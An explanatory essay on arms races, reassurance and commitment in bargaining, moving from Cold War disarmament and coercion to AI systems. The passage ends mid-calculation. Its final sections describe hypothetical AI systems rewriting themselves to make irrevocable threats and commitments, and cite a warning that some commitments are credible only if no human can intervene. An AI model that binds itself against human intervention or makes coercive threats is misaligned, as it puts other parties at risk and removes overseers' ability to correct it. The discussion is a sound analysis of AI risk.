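In 1985 the United States had more than 20,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union more than 35,000, and each government justified its arsenal by pointing to the other's. Six years later they had destroyed a whole class of missiles, Soviet troops were leaving eastern Europe, and both governments were taking nuclear weapons off their warships without waiting for a treaty. The causes are hard to separate, because over the same years the Soviet Union was running short of money, its leaders changed their aims, and it broke up at the end of 1991.

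### Spirals and aggressors

Two governments can arm against each other for decades out of the same fear that makes two armed men shoot. Jervis called this the *spiral model* in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). One government arms because it is afraid. Its rival mistakes this for preparation to attack and arms too, which seems to confirm the first government's fears. Firmness makes a spiral worse, and concessions can stop it. In his *deterrence model*, the rival is an aggressor. It sees concessions as weakness and demands more, so only firmness helps.

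The politics site Good Authority gives the naval race before 1914 as an example of a spiral. Germany built warships to discourage Britain from opposing it, and Britain responded by building more of its own and moving closer to France. The usual example of the deterrence model is the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. He occupied Prague six months later. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, governments in both models choose a harmful policy because they wrongly expect it to make the other side comply.

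A government therefore needs to know whether its rival has the payoffs of an assurance game or of a prisoner's dilemma. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, explained that it usually can't tell from the rival's behaviour, because the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or fear of loss. For example, Nikita Khrushchev seems to have put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to press the West over Berlin. That looks aggressive, but his aims in Berlin were probably to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons and to prop up East Germany, which seem defensive.

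Better information doesn't help when each side feels safe only with the larger army, because no agreement can satisfy both, even if neither wants to conquer anything. Jervis called this a "deep" security dilemma, as opposed to one that rests on mistrust.

### Concessions that invite a reply

The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way out of spirals in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension Reduction, or GRIT. A government announces a conciliatory step in advance, carries it out on schedule whatever the rival says, and invites the rival to reciprocate. It takes a bigger step if the rival does so and tries other small ones if not. Throughout, it keeps enough weapons to answer an attack.

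According to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today*, Osgood wanted each step to be small and reversible enough not to endanger the country that took it. This limits the damage from being exploited, which Jervis counted among the main obstacles to cooperation. The 1965 article *Unilateral Initiatives* adds that a step is genuine only if the country taking it does not then demand a matching one. A demand would turn the concession into a bargaining move, and the rival might then refuse to match it for fear of looking weak.

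President John F. Kennedy knew Osgood's book. In June 1963 he announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did the same. Less than two months later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned all tests except those underground. But the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both superpowers the previous autumn, so Kennedy's announcement may not have been the only cause of the treaty.

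The psychologist Svenn Lindskold and colleagues tested parts of the plan in the laboratory. In one experiment, 48 people each played 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a simulated partner, which cooperated half the time in the first ten rounds and every time in the last ten. After round ten, some players received a note promising cooperation if they cooperated. Others received a note promising cooperation unconditionally and describing it as the way for both to earn the most points. The rest received no note. Both notes increased cooperation, but the unconditional promise worked better, especially in the last ten rounds, when players could have exploited their partner every time.

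In another experiment, when a partner began to promise cooperation, players cooperated more if it had earlier answered penalties with equal ones. The effect soon faded, presumably because the partner never retaliated against players who exploited its promises. But strict tit-for-tat, which means copying the other player's last move, may not be necessary. Adding it to Osgood's plan brought no further benefit in a study of 120 people.

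Players in these games risked only points by trusting their partner, which was as cooperative as it claimed to be. An American president had far more to lose by trusting the Soviet Union and could not be sure it was as cooperative as it claimed.

### What a concession has to cost

The weakness of Osgood's safe steps is that they are safe for an aggressor too. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued in 2000 that a concession changes beliefs only to the extent that an aggressor would have been less likely than a peaceful state to make it.

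Suppose American officials think there is a 40 per cent chance that the Soviet government only wants security. Out of 100 possible Soviet governments, 40 would then be peaceful and 60 aggressive. If half of the peaceful ones and a tenth of the aggressive ones would withdraw tank divisions from central Europe, 20 peaceful governments and 6 aggressive ones would do so. Officials who see a withdrawal should therefore raise their estimate to 20/26, or 77 per cent. The table repeats this calculation for other steps, also with invented numbers.

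| What the Soviet government does | Peaceful governments that would do it | Aggressive governments that would do it | Chance that it is peaceful, starting from 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops nuclear tests after finishing a series | 90% | 80% | 43% |
| Withdraws tank divisions | 50% | 10% | 77% |
| Withdraws tank divisions it can't pay for | 90% | 60% | 50% |
| Keeps its tank divisions in place | 50% | 90% | 27% |

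In the villages' original game, a belief of 77 per cent would be well above the threshold of 1/2. In the version where armed boats burn an unarmed village, it would fall short of 5/6, but a second, equally informative concession would raise it to 94 per cent. (These thresholds apply to the chance of restraint. A peaceful government may still arm if it is frightened, so in practice the belief has to be higher.)

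An aggressor might refuse to make the same concession because it has less to gain from peace. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a rival will reciprocate a concession, and a government loses 2 if it concedes and the rival doesn't reciprocate. If the rival does, a peaceful government gains 3, but an aggressor gains only 1 because peace means giving up its conquests. On average, the peaceful government gains 0.5 by conceding and the aggressor loses 0.5, so only the peaceful one concedes. This difference meets Kydd's main condition for reassurance, that trustworthy governments must be more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. But if the chance of reciprocation falls below 40 per cent, the peaceful government also loses on average by conceding.

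An aggressor might also concede to win trust and then attack a disarmed rival. A concession is therefore more convincing if it gives up the forces needed for such an attack. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and reported strong support for it.

### Which steps the other side answered

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. On 28 July he told President Ronald Reagan that the Soviet Union would stop nuclear tests from 6 August until the new year, and for longer if the United States stopped too. He extended the halt several times, and it lasted about 19 months. The United States conducted more than 20 tests in that time.

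Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, explain why Gorbachev's offer to halt testing did not move Reagan's officials. The officials believed that the Soviet Union had rushed through an unusual number of tests before the offer, while the United States was still developing new weapons. They also remembered that Khrushchev had begun a test halt in 1958 and abruptly ended it three years later. Gorbachev had also announced his offer on television the day after writing to Reagan, which suggested to them that he wanted publicity more than agreement.

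Reagan offered to let Soviet experts measure a nuclear test in Nevada, and his spokesman told reporters about the offer just before Gorbachev announced a halt to Soviet testing. The Soviet news agency dismissed the offer as a distraction. Each government took the other's gesture for propaganda, but the halt helped revive talks on testing, and in 1988 the two sides measured explosions at each other's test sites.

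Gorbachev had more success with missiles. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which he and Reagan signed on 8 December 1987, banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles, more than twice as many as the United States, which had destroyed 846. Nogee, in *Gorbachev's Arms Control Strategy*, describes Gorbachev's acceptance of the "zero option", the American proposal to eliminate these missiles entirely, as a significant move towards the American position.

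The treaty also let each side's inspectors watch the other destroy its missiles. In the models in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, rivals eventually return to cooperation if their misperceptions are public, but can get stuck in conflict if they are private. Inspections could therefore help by giving both sides the same record of what happened.

On 7 December 1988, Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops within two years. It would disband six tank divisions stationed in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and withdraw 50,000 soldiers and 5,000 tanks from those countries. He asked for nothing in return. An invasion of western Europe would have needed these forces, so cutting them was much stronger evidence of peaceful aims than a pause in testing.

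Even so, the United States did not make a matching cut. In early 1989, the new administration of George H. W. Bush still favoured a policy of "status quo plus", as Collins notes in *Reply* (1999), a defence of his article *GRIT, Gorbachev and the end of the Cold War* (1998). In May 1989, Bush proposed equal limits on American and Soviet troops stationed in Europe, and in November 1990 the two alliances signed a treaty limiting their conventional weapons there.

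Jason Ralph, the critic Collins was replying to, argued that American officials doubted Gorbachev's ability to carry out his aims more than they doubted the aims themselves. This would be a sensible reason for caution, because a concession can reveal a leader's intentions but reveals little about his successor's. Collins thought that suspicion of Gorbachev's goals also remained strong, and that Reagan's officials had "pocketed" Soviet concessions, believing that their own toughness had produced them.

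The United States moved first in 1991. On 27 September, Bush announced that it would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, and take its strategic bombers off alert, whether or not the Soviet Union followed. Eight days later, Gorbachev announced similar withdrawals, took 503 long-range missiles off alert and halted nuclear tests for a year. This time the United States also responded to the test halt. Members of Congress proposed a one-year halt, and a nine-month version became law in October 1992. According to Bidgood and Revill, the United States has not tested since.

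There was little fear left to overcome by the time of the 1991 exchange, although it looks like a perfect success for Osgood's plan. After a failed coup in Moscow that August, Bush worried less about a Soviet attack than about who controlled the Soviet weapons. Both countries had largely finished building up their arsenals. Bush also had an envoy brief Gorbachev and then telephoned him before going on television. Bidgood and Revill conclude that rivals need a fair amount of trust to interpret such signals correctly. The exchange is therefore better evidence that unilateral steps can speed up disarmament between governments that already trust each other than that such steps can create trust.

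### Poverty, pressure or reassurance

Perhaps the Soviet Union disarmed because it could no longer afford the arms race. By most Western estimates, it was spending at least 15 per cent of its national output on its armed forces, compared with about 6 per cent in the United States. *Geneva to Moscow*, a history of the Reagan–Gorbachev summits, holds that Gorbachev's domestic reforms required a major change in foreign policy. The prospect of savings may also have helped persuade Gorbachev's sceptical advisers in 1991, when a Soviet official estimated that the October withdrawals would save about 11 billion roubles.

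Poverty also makes concessions less informative. In the numerical example, suppose a cut saves so much money that the state making it loses only 0.5, instead of 2, if its rival ignores it. The aggressor now gains 0.25 on average from conceding, so it concedes as well. American officials who attributed Soviet cuts to bankruptcy therefore had some reason not to be reassured. The same savings could explain why Gorbachev kept making concessions when the Americans didn't reciprocate.

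But poverty can't be the whole explanation, because poor governments don't always disarm. The Soviet Union was far poorer in 1946, after the German invasion, yet Stalin set about building nuclear weapons. North Korea has done the same with a tiny economy. A government that expects an attack will cut other things first. Snyder (1988) reported that Gorbachev and his aides still saw the United States as innately hostile, but believed that Soviet restraint and concessions could make it less aggressive. That belief gave them reason to think they could safely make the arms cuts that economic decline encouraged.

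Others credit Western pressure. Kieninger writes that George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, thought the path to the INF Treaty had to begin with an arms build-up because the Soviet Union would not otherwise reduce its missiles. NATO's deployment of new missiles in 1983 gave the Americans something to trade, but it also led the Soviet Union to walk out of the talks that November. The two sides reached a deal only under a different Soviet leader, so pressure alone doesn't explain the timing.

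The United States also kept competing while tensions fell. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that the United States used the negotiations on long-range weapons to tip the nuclear balance in its favour, and that the treaty of July 1991 followed the American idea of a stable balance, not a compromise between the two sides' ideas. The Soviet Union therefore did most of the reassuring.

Jervis doubts that the Cold War as a whole was a spiral of fear. Stalin needed foreign enemies to justify his rule. His successors didn't plan to invade western Europe, but they expected communism to spread and thought it their duty to help. American leaders would have been happy to keep the world as it was, but they believed that was impossible, so they tried to reduce Soviet influence wherever they could. In his view, good relations became possible only after Gorbachev gave up the idea that world politics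 was a class struggle.

If this is right, earlier American concessions might have achieved little, and the Cold War as a whole was not a mutually coercive equilibrium for most of its history. The arms race was closer to being one. Jervis thinks that from the mid-1960s fear of falling behind drove both sides' nuclear programmes more than hope of gain did. He also thinks the Soviet Union made itself less safe by preparing its army in Europe to attack, because this pushed the United States to develop more nuclear options.

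A change in Soviet aims would not have ended the arms race by itself, because the Americans still had to find out about it. The Soviets could show them by making concessions that involved real sacrifice, but this seems to have worked slowly. We can't tell how much faster the same cuts would have convinced the Americans if the Soviet Union had been richer.

### Outside guarantees

The superpowers could disarm in stages because each kept enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other. The two sides in a civil war often can't do this, because a lasting settlement usually requires them to merge their armies under one government. A rebel group that hands over its weapons may be defenceless if the government then breaks its word.

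Barbara Walter's *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997) compares how wars ended between 1940 and 1990. Negotiations settled 55 per cent of wars between states but only 20 per cent of civil wars. When an outside power promised to enforce the terms of a civil-war settlement, negotiations always succeeded, whatever the parties' original goals, ideology or ethnicity. Without such a promise, they usually failed. This suggests that many fighters wanted a settlement but were afraid to disarm first.

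A guarantor lowers the belief threshold by raising the victim's payoff, S. In the version of the villages' game with house-burning, a village disarms only if it is more than 5/6 sure that its neighbour will too. If a passing navy promises to protect the houses, S rises from −4 to 0 and the threshold falls to 1/2, without either village having to trust the other more.

Walter's comparison covers few settlements, and outside powers may offer guarantees mainly where peace already looks likely. The parties also have to believe the guarantee. The United Nations sent about 2,500 soldiers to help carry out Rwanda's 1993 peace agreement. After the genocide began in April 1994 and extremists murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers, the Security Council withdrew most of the force.

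### Assuring the target of a threat

A government that makes threats also has to convince its target that complying will avert the punishment. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of a book on coercion, argues that targets often refuse to comply, even when they fully believe the threat, because they expect to be punished either way. The coercer therefore faces an *assurance dilemma*, in which making its threat more believable can weaken the target's belief that it will be spared if it complies.

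Alice threatens to press a button that destroys Bob's 10,000 dollars unless he pays her 1,000. Let *t* be the chance that she presses it if he refuses and *a* the chance that she presses it even if he pays. Bob keeps 9,000(1 − *a*) dollars on average if he pays and 10,000(1 − *t*) if he refuses, so he should pay only if *t* is greater than 0.1 + 0.9*a*. If *t* is 60 per cent and *a* is 50 per cent, the threshold is 55 per cent, and Bob pays. Alice then starts shouting and holds her finger over the button, which raises both *t* and *a* to 90 per cent. The threshold is now 91 per cent, so Bob refuses, even though the threat is more frightening.

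Criminals linked to North Korea ran into this problem in 2017, when they used the WannaCry program to lock the files on 230,000 computers and demanded 300 to 600 dollars for each. Victims had little reason to think that paying would unlock their files, and after a week only about 300 had paid.

Governments make the same error with more at stake. In 1941 the United States restricted oil exports to Japan to stop its expansion in Asia. According to *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, President Franklin Roosevelt answered Japanese concessions in September and November with new demands, until Japan's leaders concluded that no concession would restore the oil supply. The two governments also disagreed deeply about China, so a firmer American promise to resume exports might not have prevented the war.

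During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its missiles, and he secretly offered to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Russian archives suggest that Khrushchev was ready to accept the promise even without the offer on Turkey. If so, the assurance that removing the Soviet missiles would end the threat of invasion mattered more than the additional offer.

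*The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* identifies three ways to make such assurances more believable, mostly from attempts to stop countries building nuclear weapons.

- *Separate the demands.* South Africa refused to give up its nuclear option in the 1970s and 1980s partly because it expected sanctions over apartheid to continue anyway. In the 2015 agreement with Iran, the United States tied relief from some sanctions to the nuclear programme alone.
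- *Control anyone else who could punish the target.* A promise from one government is worth little if its allies or its own legislature can impose the penalty regardless.
- *Show what is already known.* A target may fear that admitting to secret weapons will provoke new demands. Before Libya gave up its weapons programmes in 2003, American and British officials privately showed it what they had already learned about them.

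In 2011 the United States and Britain helped overthrow the Libyan government that had made this deal. When an American official proposed a "Libya model" for North Korea in 2018, a North Korean minister replied that her country had built up its forces to avoid Libya's fate.

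## Commitment races: binding oneself before the other side does

A bargainer can make a threat believable by giving up the ability to back out, as Alice does when she wires her button. If both sides can do this, each has a reason to do it first. In a *commitment race*, agents hurry to bind themselves before others do and risk committing to incompatible demands.

Schelling explained the attraction of binding oneself first in 1956 with the sale of a house. In his example, the buyer would pay up to 20,000 dollars and the seller would accept as little as 16,000. The buyer makes an irrevocable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits 5,000 dollars if he pays more than 16,000. Paying 19,000 would then cost him 24,000 in all, so the seller can only take 16,000 or keep the house. But the seller might pay the third person to release the buyer, so Schelling thought many contractual commitments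 were weaker than they looked.

Suppose everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. Whoever first names a price with these words wins. Schelling then imagined the two parties bargaining by letter. A letter binds its writer when he signs it, but the other party learns of it only when it arrives. If the buyer signs for 16,000 while the seller's demand for 19,000 is in the post, neither can change his price and there is no sale. A party who is known to be unable to receive letters has an advantage, because no message can stop him from committing.

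### Why both sides try

Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) formalized Schelling's idea. Two players announce demands at the same time, before knowing how much they would lose by backing down. If the demands are incompatible, each player privately learns how much he would lose and then decides whether to hold out. Both may demand a lot, each hoping that only the other will be able to back down.

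*Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) analyzes a simplified model in which backing down costs a player either nothing or more than the entire amount at stake, with the high cost having probability *q*. For any *q*, there is an equilibrium in which the players fail to agree with probability *q*². If *q* is below 1/2, every equilibrium carries some risk of failure, because a player whose rival will probably be free to back down is tempted to demand a lot.

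*Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2008) models two players who can each buy a binding commitment for a small fee. It repeatedly eliminates any strategy that is worse than another whatever the rival does. If commitments never fail, three outcomes remain: one player gets everything, the other gets everything, or conflict is highly likely. If commitments hold only with probability *q*, the only remaining outcome is that both players try to claim everything and end in conflict with probability *q*².

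In an earlier draft, *Disagreement and Authority* (2007), Ellingsen and Miettinen concluded that players could not reach efficient compromises even if they could pay each other. The only alternative to costly conflict was for one party to have nearly all the power.

### Three versions of a race

Whether a commitment race is a mutually coercive equilibrium depends on its payoffs. In the three versions below, two agents divide a pie of 100 and get 50 each if neither commits. The middle column lists the committing agent's payoff first.

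| | Neither commits | One commits | Both commit | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments to 60 always hold | 50, 50 | 60, 40 | 0, 0 | Chicken |
| Commitments to 90 hold half the time | 50, 50 | 70, 30 | 37.5, 37.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Haste is costly | 50, 50 | 45, 20 | 25, 25 | Assurance game |

If commitments to 60 always hold and the rival commits with probability *p*, committing brings 60(1 − *p*) on average, while waiting brings 50(1 − *p*) + 40*p* = 50 − 10*p*. Committing is better only if *p* is below 0.2. An agent that expects its rival to commit should therefore wait, so the expectation is not self-fulfilling. If neither can see what the other is doing, there is an equilibrium in which each commits with probability 0.2. They clash in 4 per cent of meetings and average 48 each. If commitments are visible, the faster agent gets 60 and the slower one 40, so each would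 give up as much as 20 to be faster, and they could waste much of the pie on speed.

Two agents are splitting 100, and each can try to commit to demanding 90. An attempt fails half the time and leaves the agent free to bargain as before, which gives each side 50 if neither is committed. An agent that tries alone gets 90 or 50, an average of 70, and its rival averages 30. If both try, an agent is equally likely to get nothing because both commitments hold, 90 because only its own holds, 10 because only its rival's holds, or 50 because both fail. That averages 37.5, with a clash a quarter of the time. Each agent therefore does better by trying, whatever its rival does, since 70 beats 50 and 37.5 beats 30. Both would be better off if neither tried, but each would still try even if it were certain the other wouldn't.

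Larger demands make this worse. An agent facing a successful commitment to 90 can get only 10 by giving way, so it has little to lose by risking a clash. If the agents demand all 100, it has nothing to lose, and attempting to commit is worthwhile whenever the probability of success is below 1. The agents then clash in a share *q*² of meetings and average 50(1 − *q*²) each. When commitments hold 90 per cent of the time, they clash in 81 per cent of meetings and average 9.5 each. Ellingsen and Miettinen found the same pattern, in which more reliable commitments leave both sides worse off.

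Committing early has a drawback if an agent doesn't yet know what is worth asking for. If both agents wait, each gets 50. If one hurries and the other waits, the hasty agent gets 45 and the patient one gets 20. If both hurry, each gets 25 on average because some of their commitments clash. When the rival waits with probability *p*, an agent can expect 20 + 30*p* from waiting and 25 + 20*p* from hurrying, so hurrying is better only if *p* is below 1/2. Each agent therefore hurries only if it thinks the other probably will, even though both would get more if both waited.

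Only this last version is strictly a self-fulfilling trap, and it is the only one in which reassurance alone can end the race. With firm commitments to 60, the agents need a way to settle who goes first.

### Do people commit to extreme demands?

The most pessimistic of these results assume that the chance of being stuck with a demand doesn't depend on its size. Dutta (2011) dropped this assumption by letting the penalty for retreating take any value in a range and letting both players learn the penalties almost exactly before deciding whether to retreat. A greedier demand then makes it harder for the rival to give in, which discourages greed by making the rival's own commitment more likely to succeed. If both players face the same uncertain penalty, disagreement never occurs in equilibrium. If their penalties are independent, the same is true as long as high penalties are likely enough.

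Dutta's example is a dispute in India between the government and Anna Hazare, a campaigner for an anti-corruption law. When they made their demands, nobody knew which side the public would take. After large rallies, everyone could see that Hazare could not retreat without losing face before a huge following, and that the government had less to lose. The government backed down.

*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) presents a later model in which the cost of backing down grows with the size of the concession. Suppose Bob has demanded 60 of the 100 points and loses half a point for every point he concedes. If Alice has demanded 80, he must concede 40 points to accept the remaining 20, at a cost of 20, so he gains nothing by yielding. If she has demanded 60, he concedes 20 points to accept the remaining 40, at a cost of 10, and ends up with 30. Alice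 therefore has a reason to limit her demand so that Bob gains by yielding. In this model, bargainers agree immediately if they know each other well enough to abandon any plan that both dislike.

Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had 288 students in Jena divide 12 euros with a stranger in each of 16 rounds. One player proposed a division, and the other could reject it, which left the proposer with 2 euros and the responder with nothing. In one version, the responder could commit to a minimum share before the proposal. A purely selfish responder should have demanded 10 euros, since the proposer could do no better than accept the remaining 2, but no responder did so. In another version, both players could commit at the same time, and both mostly committed to the equal split. Across the two versions, responders' commitments averaged about 6.4 euros.

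By the late rounds, almost every pair in both versions reached agreement, while rejections stayed common among pairs who could not commit at all. So the power to commit helped these strangers agree, even though there were two reasonable ideas of a fair split. Splitting the 12 euros equally gives each player 6, but splitting the gain from agreeing equally gives the proposer 7 and the responder 5, because the proposer starts with 2 euros.

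The experiment is good evidence against the prediction that people who can commit will demand nearly everything. It is weaker evidence about racing, because the rules fixed when the players committed, so nobody could gain by hurrying. Chlaß and Miettinen also describe a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which responders made much the same commitments whether or not they would learn of the proposer's commitment first. A bargainer facing such responders would have little reason to rush to commit first.

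### Machines that can rewrite themselves

Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) argues that advanced AI systems may bind themselves too early. It focuses on *consequentialists*, meaning agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their situation came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who is likely to give way and unlikely to retaliate. It will also give in to a credible threat, even if the threatener created the danger on purpose, unless giving in would invite too many more threats. An agent that commits first can therefore largely control those that commit later.

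An agent counts as committing first if it commits before learning what the other will do, regardless of which acts earlier in time. It can learn this just by thinking carefully about the other, so it may want to commit before it has thought much at all, like Schelling's bargainer who can't receive letters. The agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. They have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. When they meet many years later, each sees the other's reasonable request as an attack, and neither can back down from all-out war.

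Two systems could disagree in good faith about how to divide a resource. Suppose A and B must share 100 units of computing power. A can use all of it, but B can use no more than 50. The *Nash bargaining solution* maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, which gives each system 50 units. The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain, so A gets 66.7 units and B gets 33.3, two-thirds of what each could use.

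If A has adopted the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and B the Nash rule, A insists on 66.7 units and B on 50. Together they demand 116.7, and each regards the other as the bully. If each had adopted the other's rule, they would have demanded only 83.3 and had no quarrel. They therefore fight only if each holds the standard that favours it, which may well happen when systems choose their standards with their own interests in mind.

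One objection is that systems clever enough to be dangerous would see the disaster coming. Kokotajlo replied that the pressure to commit early could make them act before they were that clever. Another objection is that extreme threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He answered that a program could bind itself just by changing its code, and might be harder to retaliate against than a person. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, which could have ended badly if she had been able to bind herself to it.

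The argument shows how a race could start, but not how likely one is, and Kokotajlo himself was not certain that such races were a big problem. The argument also leaves open which of the three pie games the systems would be playing. He thought the first to commit could get much more than the second, which points to Chicken or a prisoner's dilemma. The race would be a self-fulfilling trap only if premature commitments were mistaken so often that even the winner would have done better if both had waited. Dutta's more hopeful results don't carry over easily, because they depend on large concessions being harder to make than small ones, while a program that has deleted its ability to retreat will hold out whatever the size of the demand.

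More ordinary systems could also compete to commit. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises the possibility of an "arms race" between AI assistants, in which those better able to bind themselves get better deals for their users, potentially at other people's expense. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that some commitments may be credible only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand decisions over to machines. It also warns that agents able to make credible promises may be able to make credible threats as well.

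### Choosing a policy before learning anything

Some writers expect advanced systems to escape these races by being *updateless*. An updateless agent chooses its whole policy as if it had not yet learned anything, then follows that policy whatever it learns.

Suppose someone who can predict Bob's behaviour tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks Bob for 100 dollars. If it lands tails, he gives Bob 1,000 dollars, but only if Bob would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 450 dollars on average. After heads, paying just costs Bob 100 dollars, so an ordinary agent in his place refuses. An updateless agent pays, because it would have chosen that policy before the toss.

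In the game with firm commitments to 60, an ordinary agent that sees its rival commit will settle for 40. The rival can foresee this, so it has a reason to commit. An updateless agent might have chosen a policy of refusing such demands, and a rival that knew this would gain nothing by making them.

But an updateless agent might also choose to demand 60 itself, whatever it later learns. Suppose two such agents each start out believing there is only a 10 per cent chance that the other will commit. Each then expects to get 54 on average by committing and 49 by waiting, so both commit and get nothing. Each made the best choice given its initial beliefs, but those beliefs were wrong, and the agents had ruled out changing course when they found out.

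Martín Soto makes this argument more generally in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024). Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, objected that Soto had made updateless agents sound afraid of information. In Yudkowsky's view, such an agent can safely learn anything, because it will respond as its earlier self would have wanted.

Soto agreed but replied that the earlier self still has to decide which actions should depend on what the agent learns. If the agent yields whenever it sees that its rival has committed, it avoids a clash but encourages the rival to commit. If it never yields, it can't be exploited in this way but may end up fighting. Which policy is better depends on the agent's initial beliefs about its rivals, and Soto knew of no convincing argument that most very intelligent agents would start with compatible beliefs.

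He also did not think greater intelligence would necessarily solve the problem. A stronger Go player finds it easier to beat a human but no easier to beat a copy of itself. Similarly, smarter bargainers can find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to take a little more than their share.

A commenter suggested a compromise in which agents respond freely to the results of their own thinking but stay updateless about what they observe. Thinking would then never put an agent at a disadvantage by its own standards, so the agent would have no reason to commit before thinking things through. Soto doubted that all agents would accept this limit if some could gain by ignoring it. The commenter was willing to lose some bargains to such agents in exchange for a simpler rule.

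Yudkowsky seems right that updateless agents need not fear information, but this doesn't answer Soto's worry. An updateless agent uses its initial beliefs consistently, whether or not they are accurate. Two such agents can still clash if they start with badly mistaken beliefs about each other.

### Agreements that bind only if everyone signs

The agents that try to commit to 90 could sign a contract in which each agrees to stop trying, provided the other signs too. If both sign, they get 50 each instead of averaging 37.5. If only one signs, nothing changes, so signing is safe even for an agent that doesn't trust its rival.

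*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) calls a commitment device *multilateral* if it needs the consent of several parties, as a contract does. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) builds such a device into a game for learning agents. At each step, every agent proposes an action, decides whether to commit to the combined plan, and chooses what to do if there is no agreement. The plan binds the agents only if they all commit to it; otherwise, they all act freely.

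Such a device can't help an agent whose rival has already committed by other means, since a contract signed then would only formalize the rival's terms. The agents must also agree on a plan. Even if both prefer an agreement to a clash, they may still disagree over whether to split the gains 60–40 or 40–60.

Conditions can also make threats more effective. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, studied irrevocable commitments that can depend on the content of other agents' commitments, as smart contracts (programs that run automatically on a blockchain) can. Their example is the secret letter in which each new British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. Suppose an enemy could read the letter and had already ordered its own submarines to attack if the letter called for retaliation.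 The prime minister would then have to choose between provoking an attack and leaving the country undefended. If Britain had committed first, it could have put the enemy in the same position.

Some games are immune to such attacks. If all the players have the same favourite outcome and would reach it anyway, no commitment can help one of them at the others' expense. The thermostat prisoners would be in this position if they played only one round. In other games, a small change in the rules can determine whether an attack is possible. Landis and Schwartzbach compared two systems for holding a buyer's payment until the goods arrive. In one, the seller could use a self-executing program to force the buyer to dispute the delivery of goods she had received, and so lose her deposit. The other system was immune. Landis and Schwartzbach also proved that checking a game for this weakness is computationally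 hard in general.

Agents may prefer to make commitment harder for everyone. Schelling noted that negotiators often bind themselves by staking their reputations in public, so two sides that both fear a deadlock may agree to keep their talks secret. In groups, the effect of commitment depends on the voting rule. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* considers players who declare that they will reject any proposal giving them less than a chosen minimum. If a deal needs everyone's consent, there is always an equilibrium in which such declarations waste part of the gains. Under any majority rule, every equilibrium is efficient, presumably because the others can reach a deal without a player who asks for too much.

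### A delay before commitments bind

A waiting period would give agents a chance to notice that their commitments clash. Suppose Alice and Bob must register their demands with a body they both trust, and each demand becomes binding an hour later. Alice registers a demand for 60 at noon, and Bob does the same a minute later, before he hears of hers. Both would get nothing if their demands were binding immediately, but the delay gives them almost an hour to decide whether to withdraw.

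The waiting period could set off another race, in which each side tries to be first to convince the other that it won't withdraw. Two further rules are meant to prevent this.

- *Secret decisions.* Before the hour is up, each files a final decision in a scrambled form that nobody can read but that later proves what it was. Anyone who learns a decision early can cancel the commitment, so neither agent can safely reveal that it is going to hold firm.
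- *Conditions for the later agent only.* Bob registered second, so he can file "I withdraw if Alice doesn't". Alice can't make her decision depend on his.

If Bob files this decision and Alice stands firm, she gets 60 and he gets 40. They still race to register first, but if Bob loses the race, he gives up 10 points instead of all 50. Another rule could let Alice make her decision depend on a later offer from Bob, if he allows it. He could then propose something that both prefer, such as working together to create a larger total and giving her 62 of it.

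Bob might stand firm even though he registered second, hoping to frighten Alice or gain a reputation for ruthlessness. Alice could also tell Bob her decision openly and pay a trusted agent to file it for her, without revealing the key to the scrambled version. Bob would then believe her but have no proof with which to cancel the commitment. The hardest problem is probably getting everyone to use the register, because an agent that can bind itself just as firmly elsewhere can avoid the delay. Self-modifying systems that have never met would be especially hard to enroll.

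### A proposed solution and its flaw

The April 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposes a solution for superintelligent systems (ASI) so far apart that each can learn the other's commitments only by simulating it. The post argues that such systems don't need to rush. Each can think for as long as it likes and make a moderate commitment, provided it does so before simulating the other, because any threat it then discovers comes too late to influence that commitment.

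Two systems that commit blindly may still ask for slightly too much, so the post adds graded punishments. Suppose each demands 51 per cent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, and then a further half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. If *x* is the share each ends up with, then

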